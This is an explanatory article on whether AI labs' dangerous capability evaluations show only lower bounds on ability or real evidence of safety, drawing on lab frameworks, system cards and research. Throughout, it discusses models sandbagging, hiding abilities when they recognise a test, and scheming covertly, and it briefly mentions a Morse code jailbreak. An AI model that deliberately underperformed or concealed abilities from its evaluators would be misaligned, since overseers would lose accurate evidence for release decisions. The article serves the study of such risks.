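# How AI Labs Present Safety Test Results: As Lower Bounds on Capability or as Evidence of Safety

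## What are the two ways to read a safety test result?

AI labs, the companies that build general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, test their strongest models for abilities that could help cause severe harm. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. The usual concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Labs publish many of the results, usually with a conclusion about whether the model is fit for release. People disagree about how far the results support that conclusion.

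Suppose a lab gives a new model 20 hard biology tasks, of the sort that someone making a dangerous pathogen would have to get through, and the model solves 3. The lab could write that the model can solve at least 3 of these 20 tasks, which follows from the test. It could also write that the model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon and is safe to release, but the test does not show that.

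The model may have failed 17 of the tasks because it lacks the knowledge. But it may also have refused to answer, worked without a search tool that a real user would have, or been given one attempt when ten would have been enough. It may even have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The score is 3 out of 20 in every case. To conclude from it that the model is safe to release, the lab has to add assumptions, which may be good ones, about the tasks, the testing and the people who might misuse the model.

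A safety test result can be read as a lower bound, showing the least a model can do, or as assurance, meaning evidence that the model is safe enough or lacks a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept only the lower-bound reading. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn the best out of a model, so its failures don't establish an upper limit on its ability. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, is more hopeful. According to its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), a good assessment can establish that risk is "sufficiently low". Yet the Forum advises readers to interpret negative results "cautiously", even from its most realistic kind of test. Its position is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's than it first appears, because it relies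 on expert judgement and safety margins as well as scores to conclude that risk is "sufficiently low".

Labs use both styles of wording. For biological and chemical risks, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) was "unable to rule out" that most of the models tested belonged in a "yellow zone" of heightened concern. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

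The lower-bound reading is also limited, because "at least 3 of 20" counts the tasks a model completed and doesn't measure how much it would help someone build a weapon. The answers may have been in the model's training data, and a real attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes getting from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk as the main gap in the evidence on chemical and biological weapons, and leaves open whether current tests underestimate or overestimate the danger.

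### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Labs run three kinds of test, and much confusion comes from using the result of one to answer the question behind another.

Capability tests, such as the biology tasks above, measure what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes several common designs. Testers may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the lab has already judged safe. They may test one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. Or they may have novices work through a simulation of part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how the groups do. If the novices with the model reliably get further, the model can help novices. If they do no better, the model may not help them, or the study may have had too few participants to detect the difference.

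Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. The distinction matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, proof that a system can complete a task is poor evidence about when it will attempt it. In one design, called a honeypot, testers put the model in a situation where it could do harm, apparently unnoticed, and watch what it does. If it does harm, it has the tendency, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can expose misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what the developers intended, but can never give robust evidence that a model is aligned.

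Safeguard tests examine a model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters that check its inputs and outputs. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past these protections. Anthropic also pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty. One working jailbreak proves that an attacker can break the safeguards. If nobody finds one, how much we can conclude depends largely on who was looking. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives a goal from February 2026 in which the company acknowledged that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its methods could simulate. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers discovered only after one model's release that it consistently gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code.

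A good result on one kind of safety test does not imply a good result on another. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring dangerous capabilities, therefore scores knowledge and refusal separately. One model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, while another may refuse most requests but give usable help on the few it answers.

In all three kinds, testers prove that a problem exists when they find and reproduce it, but failing to find one proves little by itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives no harmful answer to 520 independent prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That may be all a lab needs for a common type of harm. It is weak evidence for a rare and catastrophic type, because a rate just under that limit would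 still mean about 5,700 harmful answers over a million similar requests. A gap in testing also doesn't show that a danger exists, only that testing hasn't ruled it out.

### Thresholds, elicitation and mitigations

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's policy calls for stronger protections. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. That description includes no number, so to rule the threshold in or out (conclude that a model has or has not reached it), someone at the lab has to judge what a score implies about real people and real weapons. The Frontier Model Forum counts this among the most challenging parts of an assessment.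 A model that scores 3 out of 20 could be above or below the threshold, depending on which 3 tasks it solved and how much they matter to an attacker.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can change a result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type. Project Naptime later ran the same model with better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and the model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have understated the model's single-attempt success rate by a factor of fourteen.

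Labs do not always catch such shortfalls in time. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. The Frontier Model Forum advises labs to match the effort realistic attackers would make and add a margin, since outsiders often find better techniques within months of a release.

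Mitigations are the safeguards that a lab adds to a model, and a score depends heavily on whether they were on during the test. A result is called pre-mitigation if the lab tested a version without the safeguards that ship with the model, and post-mitigation if the version had them. Suppose that 10 of the 17 failures in the biology example were refusals. That means the model tried only 10 tasks and solved 3, and nobody knows how it would have done on the 10 it refused. If it never refused, it might score anything from 3 to 13.

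A post-mitigation score better indicates what an ordinary user will encounter, while a pre-mitigation score better indicates what someone could get after breaking the safeguards or stealing the model. Some developers therefore keep a version that rarely refuses, only for testing. OpenAI planned to test both versions from the start. A forum summary of its first policy of December 2023, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, lists evaluations before and after mitigation. A reader who does not know which version produced a low score cannot tell whether the model lacked the capability or refused to answer.

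### Where the results appear

Test results and the claims that labs build on them appear in four types of document.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which tests it runs and what follows from the results. The lab writes it before it has a particular model to test and revises it as it learns; Anthropic's reached version 3.4 in July 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that these policies typically schedule tests during training, before release and afterwards. They also contain the rules for drawing a conclusion from a score, which differ from lab to lab.

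A system card, which some labs call a model card or model report, is the report a lab publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Most developers of the most capable models publish their safety evaluations in this form, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). For most models, the individual scores are in the system card.

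A risk report covers more than one model and is openly an argument. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Its own specialists draft the report, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. Besides test results, the report must give an overall assessment of risk and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the numbered claim that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In a later section on limitations, the company concedes that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. This is the assurance reading in the form most useful to a critic, because the lab makes the claim outright and names a way it could be false.

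A safety case is stricter still, at least in principle. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument in which a developer uses evidence to show that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The developer writes it before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and then the decision-makers, such as a board or a regulator, read it. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Besides showing that it followed its own framework, the developer must justify the framework and explain why a model below its thresholds is safe to deploy. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but AI labs are newer to them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the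 rigour of those industries.

### Who relies on the stronger sentence

A result such as "at least 3 of 20" does not settle whether to release a model. Before a release, somebody has to make the stronger claim that the model is safe enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. A model that reaches the "High" threshold may be released only once the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Labs therefore cannot simply give up the assurance reading, and what matters is the evidence they offer for it.

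Kaur observes that labs present their results in system cards and press releases as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. The legal stakes are also rising. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

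News coverage focuses more on the verdict than on the scores. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The report was about a judgement of whether the protections were good enough, which a count of solved tasks cannot settle.

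## When does a test that found nothing count as evidence of safety?

A low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model could not have done much better. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability, because testers cannot tell when they have seen the model's best performance.

In-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its prompt without further training, makes it harder to treat a test that found nothing as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks during use, for instance from a manual that an attacker pastes in.

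Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that a test that found nothing can be evidence of safety against human misuse, but they think current evaluations fall well short of providing it. A lab worried about human attackers needs to know only what those attackers could get a model to do, not everything the model could do. If testers are better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities and still find nothing, that is some evidence that attackers will find nothing either. Testers can have real advantages, such as a version of the model that rarely refuses, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). They keep these advantages only while attackers cannot steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Barnett and Thiergart see no equivalent argument for a model acting on its own, because the model may be better at using its abilities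 than any tester is at finding them.

Some outside testers have declined to present their results as evidence of safety. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government AI safety institutes, told readers of their joint report on OpenAI's o1 not to treat the results as an indication that the system was safe or fit for release.

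### From a low score to a ceiling

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even if nobody tries to stop it. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) observed that AI developers were relying mainly on such arguments. The paper is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the assumptions it lists apply to any inability argument.

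A capability test can be divided into four steps, which testers often take without writing them down. First, they work out which abilities a harmful act requires and how those abilities depend on one another. Second, they choose tasks to measure the abilities. Third, they run the tasks and estimate how likely the model is to be able to do each one. Finally, they combine the estimates into a judgement about whether the model could carry out the harmful act. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look incapable.

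The list of abilities has to cover every route to the harm, and the tasks have to cover every ability on the list. If some tasks are missing, poor performance on the existing ones has to predict poor performance on the missing ones. Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for showing that a list is complete. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, shows how coverage limits a conclusion. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It solved 74 of the 76 easy challenges, 11 of the 13 medium ones and 1 of the 13 hard ones. Google held that poor performance on such challenges could rule out full automation of cyberattacks, but not significant help to a human attacker. The challenges did not cover every stage of an attack. A system working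 alone has to manage every stage, so failure at the tested stages would rule out full automation, but a human could still get help with an untested stage and do the rest.

The tasks must also be realistic enough for performance on them to predict what the model would do in actual use. The most useful tasks for ruling out a danger test skills that an attacker needs. Google described its multiple-choice biology questions as testing knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that can't answer them is therefore less likely to be dangerous, but passing the test doesn't show that it is. Once models pass such a test, it can no longer help rule out the danger. Anthropic reached that point with part of LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, and wrote in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation".

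Elicitation has to bring out performance close to the best the model can do, or the testers need a sound estimate of the gap. Past gains from better techniques are one basis for such an estimate. Balesni and colleagues recommend up-to-date scaffolding, repeated rounds of finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct solutions wherever possible. This work takes money and time, and because the best techniques keep changing, no fixed checklist can guarantee that a lab has done enough.

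A test that found nothing is evidence of safety only if the model was also trying to do well. To show that it wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, a lab can argue that the model isn't capable of it, monitor the model's reasoning for signs that it intends to underperform, or take steps that would defeat an attempt. The first argument can be circular. Sandbagging requires a model to understand its situation and plan around its testers, and labs check for those abilities with more tests, which a capable enough model could also fail on purpose. Balesni and colleagues therefore say that a lab cannot use this argument when it is testing for the abilities that sandbagging requires. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model was not competent enough at stealth and situational awareness to reach the company's threshold for undermining human control.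 The model had solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Those scores are reassuring only if there is a separate reason to think that the model was trying.

Monitoring can give testers reason to believe that a model isn't hiding its abilities, as long as the model has to reason in plain text that people or other models can read. The main active step is fine-tuning, in which testers train the model on good solutions to one batch of tasks and then test it on fresh tasks from the same pool. A model that performs well on the first batch should find it hard to feign inability on the second. But the training solutions have to be at least as good as the best the model could produce itself, and they have to suit the way it works. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that is best at solving physics problems by simulation. If testers train it only on exact derivations,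 it may stop trying simulations, and its score will understate its ability. Fine-tuning is also less reliable for long tasks, because over many steps a model can end up in situations unlike anything in its training examples. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody has good solutions to train on for abilities beyond those of any human.

Even a correct ceiling goes out of date when a lab updates its model, which is another reason to add a margin. Google sets alert thresholds well below the levels at which it believes a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm. In its May 2025 model card, Google wrote that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, it "can assume" that models developed before the next round of tests would not reach the dangerous level. That summer, in *Gemini 2.5*, it said only that they were "unlikely" to reach it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did reach the alert threshold for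 assisting cyberattacks, and Google responded as intended, with plans to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee that a model will reach the alert threshold first. It could go from the alert threshold to the dangerous level between two tests, or one improvement in training could take it past both at once.

### What 50 failures can prove

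Suppose that all these assumptions hold and a model fails the same task 50 times in a row. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher success rate would produce an unbroken run of failures less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

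p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, the limit is 5.8%, the highest success rate consistent with 50 failures at that level of confidence. It is not an estimate of the model's actual rate, which might be zero.

Even if all 50 test attempts fail, an attacker who can keep trying could still be almost certain to succeed. If the true success rate were at the 5.8% limit, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.05 squared, or 0.25%, so an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failures.

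| Failures with no success | 95% upper limit on success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 45% |
| 5,840 | 0.051% | 5% |

To bring the last column down to 5%, testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker gets. That is feasible for short prompts but very expensive for tasks that take a model hours.

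Published results are often near the top of this table. Google's model failed all 50 trials on each of 8 of the 11 situational awareness tests, so its true success rate on each could still be as high as 5.8%. In its cybersecurity tests, Google ran between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a stricter check for danger than averaging the attempts, but a model that failed a challenge 10 times could still have a one in four chance of solving it on each attempt.

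These limits hold only for the tasks and set-up that the testers used. If a tool was broken in all 50 attempts at a task, the result gives almost no information about how the model would do with a working tool. The same goes for how it would do with a different prompt, a larger budget or fine-tuning. If the testers instead ran 50 different tasks once each, the limit applies to the average success rate over tasks of that sort, and the model may still reliably do a kind of task they left out.

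Real attackers don't make independent attempts either. They learn from their failures, so the last column may understate their chances. Repeated attempts are most useful, though, to someone who can tell which one worked. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has gained access to a server, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not know for weeks.

### How much the set-up has changed the score

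Two cases from 2025 show how much a score can vary without any change in the model. Both involve RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks. A score of 0 means the model did not improve on the solution it was given, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert's solution.

In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 on a modified set of four of these tasks, up from 0.21 for the model's predecessor, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet widely called Sonnet 3.6. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model on the same subset. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, compared with a gain of only 0.03 between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap.

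A score of 0.51 might not have changed the verdict, since it is still well below the expert level. But Anthropic was using its tests of AI research to rule out a danger, reasoning that a model that fails most of them is unlikely to speed up AI research greatly. The distance below the expert level matters for that purpose, and METR's result cut it from 0.79 to 0.49 for the older model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites a more general finding by METR that, on certain tasks that require a model to act as an agent, differences in elicitation affected capabilities much more than differences between model versions.

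Google's RE-Bench score for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the scoring method. Google first calculated a score of about 0.15, based on single attempts. It then recalculated the result by METR's method, which credits the best of several attempts, and the May 2025 model card gives 0.73. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which introduced the benchmark, explains why the method makes such a difference. Most of the AI agents' solutions scored close to 0, but a few were very successful, and the agents submitted new solutions more than ten times faster than human experts. A researcher who can run every solution and keep the best will get something closer to 0.73 than to 0.15. Google nonetheless kept its argument that the model's "poor median performance" made it unlikely to speed up research significantly, although the median is the wrong measure for a user who discards the failures.

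Newer models have since overtaken these scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's run logs, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97. That figure comes from pass/fail scoring, so it isn't comparable with the earlier ones, but a benchmark that a model nearly always passes no longer provides much evidence of what the model can't do.

Scores still depend on how a test is set up. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, raised the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They also let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit up to 999 answers in a single run. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though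 this figure is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised scores by 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models. Extra tokens added only about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark whose usual budget is already large, and on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

More testing effort doesn't always reveal a much stronger model, and labs can check whether it does by plotting the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound. On the institute's capture-the-flag tasks, scores for all ten models were still rising even at a cap of 50 million tokens. A curve that levels off is better evidence of a ceiling, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or another way of using the tokens might still raise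 the score. They also found that newer models reach higher scores at large budgets, so tests with a fixed budget may understate ability more as models improve.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the model's score by 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. A test without feedback may therefore understate what a model can do for an attacker who can check each attempt.

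### Would a dangerous model have produced the same report?

A lab can rarely be certain of any of the assumptions behind an inability argument, so a clean result can be only partial evidence of safety. One way to judge the strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result from a safe model divided by the probability of a clean result from a dangerous one. If the ratio is 1, the result is not evidence either way.

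As a hypothetical example, suppose that before testing, experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, and that a safe model would produce a clean result 95% of the time. If the testing is strong, a dangerous model might produce a clean result only 5% of the time. A clean result is then 19 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and it lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 1.3%. If the testing is weak and a dangerous model would produce a clean result half the time, a clean result is only 1.9 times as likely from a safe model, and the chance of danger falls to 11.6%. If a dangerous model would produce a clean result 90% of the time, the chance of danger is still 19.1% after the test.

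The lab could publish the same scores in all three cases. A reader can tell them apart only by knowing the tools used, the number of attempts, the version of the model tested, and whether the testers had shown that their methods find dangerous abilities when they are present. This is hard to show because labs have few models known to be dangerous. A partial substitute is a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden ability or a bad goal so that others can try to find it.

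Evaluation awareness makes a clean result weaker evidence because a dangerous model that recognises the test can hide its ability. If there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model would do this on the strong test, its chance of a clean result is 30% plus 5% of the remaining 70%, or 33.5%. The ratio falls from 19 to 2.8, and a clean result leaves an 8.1% chance that the model is dangerous. Even if the test exposed every dangerous model that did not hide its ability, the ratio would rise only to 3.2.

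A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, and a safe model may recognise one too. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from its own testing in 2026, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and criticised the strength of its reasoning in several places. According to an automated summary on PulseAugur, METR's concerns included the possibility that evaluation awareness had weakened the assessments of the model's alignment. This evidence is too limited to estimate the size of the problem, and the 30% above is only an illustration.

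### When weak tests add up

Labs can reply that no single test has to establish safety on its own. This is sound if the tests would miss a dangerous model for different reasons. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test and a dangerous one passes half the time. If five such tests are independent, a dangerous model has a one in 32 chance of passing them all, so five passes lower a 20% chance of danger to about 0.8%.

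Now suppose that one flaw affects all five tests. Perhaps the same poor scaffolding holds the model back each time, or the model recognises every test as a test. A dangerous model that passes one test will then pass them all, so the combined ratio stays at 2 and the chance of danger stays at 11%, however many similar tests the lab adds. A long list of results in a system card may be closer to this case than to the first, especially if one team ran all the tests with the same tools.

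Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, from 2025, drew on a wider mix of evidence. METR (2025), which reviewed it, lists general capability tests, tests aimed at specific threats, an alignment audit, trials with model organisms, the observed behaviour of deployed models, similarity to earlier models, and the safeguards in place. Both kinds of capability test could easily share a weakness in elicitation. If the lab was wrong about earlier models, relying on similarity to them repeats the mistake. The behaviour of deployed models is more independent evidence because it comes from real use, which a model is less likely to treat as a test, but rare or well-hidden harmful behaviour may go unnoticed there too.

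Balesni and colleagues suggest another check, in which a lab tests a series of models at regular steps in general ability and tracks their scores on dangerous tasks. If the scores have risen with each step and then drop or stall for a stronger model, the lab has reason to suspect sandbagging and investigate. The check works only if the relevant abilities grow predictably from one model to the next, and it would miss a model that deliberately kept its scores in line with the trend.

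## How do labs' safety frameworks turn a score into a verdict?

Labs' safety frameworks set out how they will act on evidence that is nearly always incomplete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous ability and the protections for each level. At all three companies, people make the final judgement, and no formula converts a test score into a verdict. The frameworks differ most in what they tell those people to do when test results are inconclusive.

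### OpenAI: a lower bound and a holistic judgement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model reaches High if it would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it would open up a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or fully engineering a biological threat without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

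OpenAI designs its tests to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

OpenAI runs automated tests called scalable evaluations on every model that the framework covers before releasing it. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance to signal that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who recommend what safeguards a model needs. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of expert red-teaming.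 OpenAI's leadership has the final say, and a committee of the board oversees its decisions.

OpenAI writes that a determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test methods were. If the scalable evaluations stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may judge that the model is below both High and Critical and stop there. That rule comes one page after the sentence about lower bounds, and the two are consistent only if OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds low enough to allow for ability that its testers failed to draw out. OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account but gives no figure for it.

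OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, is more explicit about unclear evidence. It explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. This is a precautionary designation, in which a lab applies a threshold's protections because it can't show that the model falls short.

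If testers suspect sandbagging, the Preparedness Framework lets them either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or work from "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. Here OpenAI does ask for an upper bound, though it doesn't explain how to calculate one.

### Anthropic: the precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4

The best-documented precautionary designation is Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic then grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before. A model needed ASL-3 protections once it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2.

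Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes who chose the safety level. The Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote a report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the decision. The testers had examined versions from several points in training, including some without any training to refuse harmful requests. Because different versions were strong in different areas, the decision-makers received every version's scores. This cautious choice made them less likely to overlook an ability seen in an earlier version if the final one was weak.

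Anthropic wrote of Opus 4 that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", and it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". It ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 protections on Opus 4, and it ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections on Sonnet 4, the weaker model.

Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers was more concerning. Several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. These findings did not show that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status". The company was still determining whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections and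 kept open the option of returning to ASL-2.

Anthropic had decided to act before it had the results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged "sufficiently far below" the threshold, it resolved to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed and expected to improve them with use. They included classifiers, separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs, and security measures such as requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would block some legitimate requests and add to its computing costs.

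A precautionary designation therefore reflects a lab's evidence as much as its model. A lab may be unable to rule out a dangerous capability because the model has become more dangerous, or because the tests have become too easy to separate a dangerous model from a safe one. The ASL-3 label is thus not a measurement of what Opus 4 could do.

The other two verdicts are claims about what the models could not do, so they need the kind of evidence an inability argument requires. Anthropic worded the Sonnet 4 verdict in two ways. It wrote in the system card that the model's improvements "remained below" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern, and in its report on the new protections that they "did not approach" those thresholds. The second claim is stronger, since a model just under a threshold would satisfy only the first.

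Under its policy, Anthropic had to determine that any model released with ASL-3 protections didn't need ASL-4. A lab with tiered protections can adopt one tier as a precaution only if it is confident that the model doesn't need the next, unless it is willing to go straight to the highest tier.

### Anthropic: from thresholds to risk reports

Ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold became harder with each generation. In early 2025 Anthropic could place Claude 3.7 Sonnet well below the weapons threshold, but three months later it couldn't do the same for Claude Opus 4. Its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 rested partly on subjective assessments.

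Anthropic's current policy relies more on risk reports, which consider test results alongside evidence about safeguards and about how models behave in use. The August 2026 report's conclusion that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities depends on this combination, because no single test could establish it. This approach suits evidence that has become too mixed for a simple pass or fail, and it lets Anthropic state where its argument is weak. But outsiders will find it harder to tell which result would have changed the company's mind, whereas a threshold tied to a test at least gives them a score to watch.

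Anthropic still uses thresholds for weapons. It treats Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. CB-1 is the chemical and biological counterpart of the weapons threshold that called for ASL-3 protections. CB-2, the next level up, covers novel and more destructive weapons. Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4 likewise applied the lower level and ruled out the higher one.

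### Google DeepMind: an alarm below the danger level

Google DeepMind builds its margin into the test by setting alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its Frontier Safety Framework calls those levels "critical capability levels" and the tests used to give warning of them "early-warning evaluations." METR includes the framework in its comparison of twelve developers' policies.

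When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google further assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google finds that the model has reached that level, its 2025 framework requires a safety case, which a corporate governance body must judge adequate before general release.

When evidence is unclear, Google first does more testing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by applying the next level's protections. Google's approach gives a firmer answer if there is time to get one. But the longer the follow-up testing takes, the longer the model may be in use with protections meant for a less capable system.

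The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover both progress between tests and ability that the testers failed to elicit. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 and the alert threshold to 60, and a model scores 59. If further training adds 10 points before the next test and an attacker's better scaffolding adds 15, the model reaches 84 without triggering an alert, because the 20-point margin is enough for either gain alone but not for both.

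### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's designation of Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, began as a precaution and later became firm. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation.

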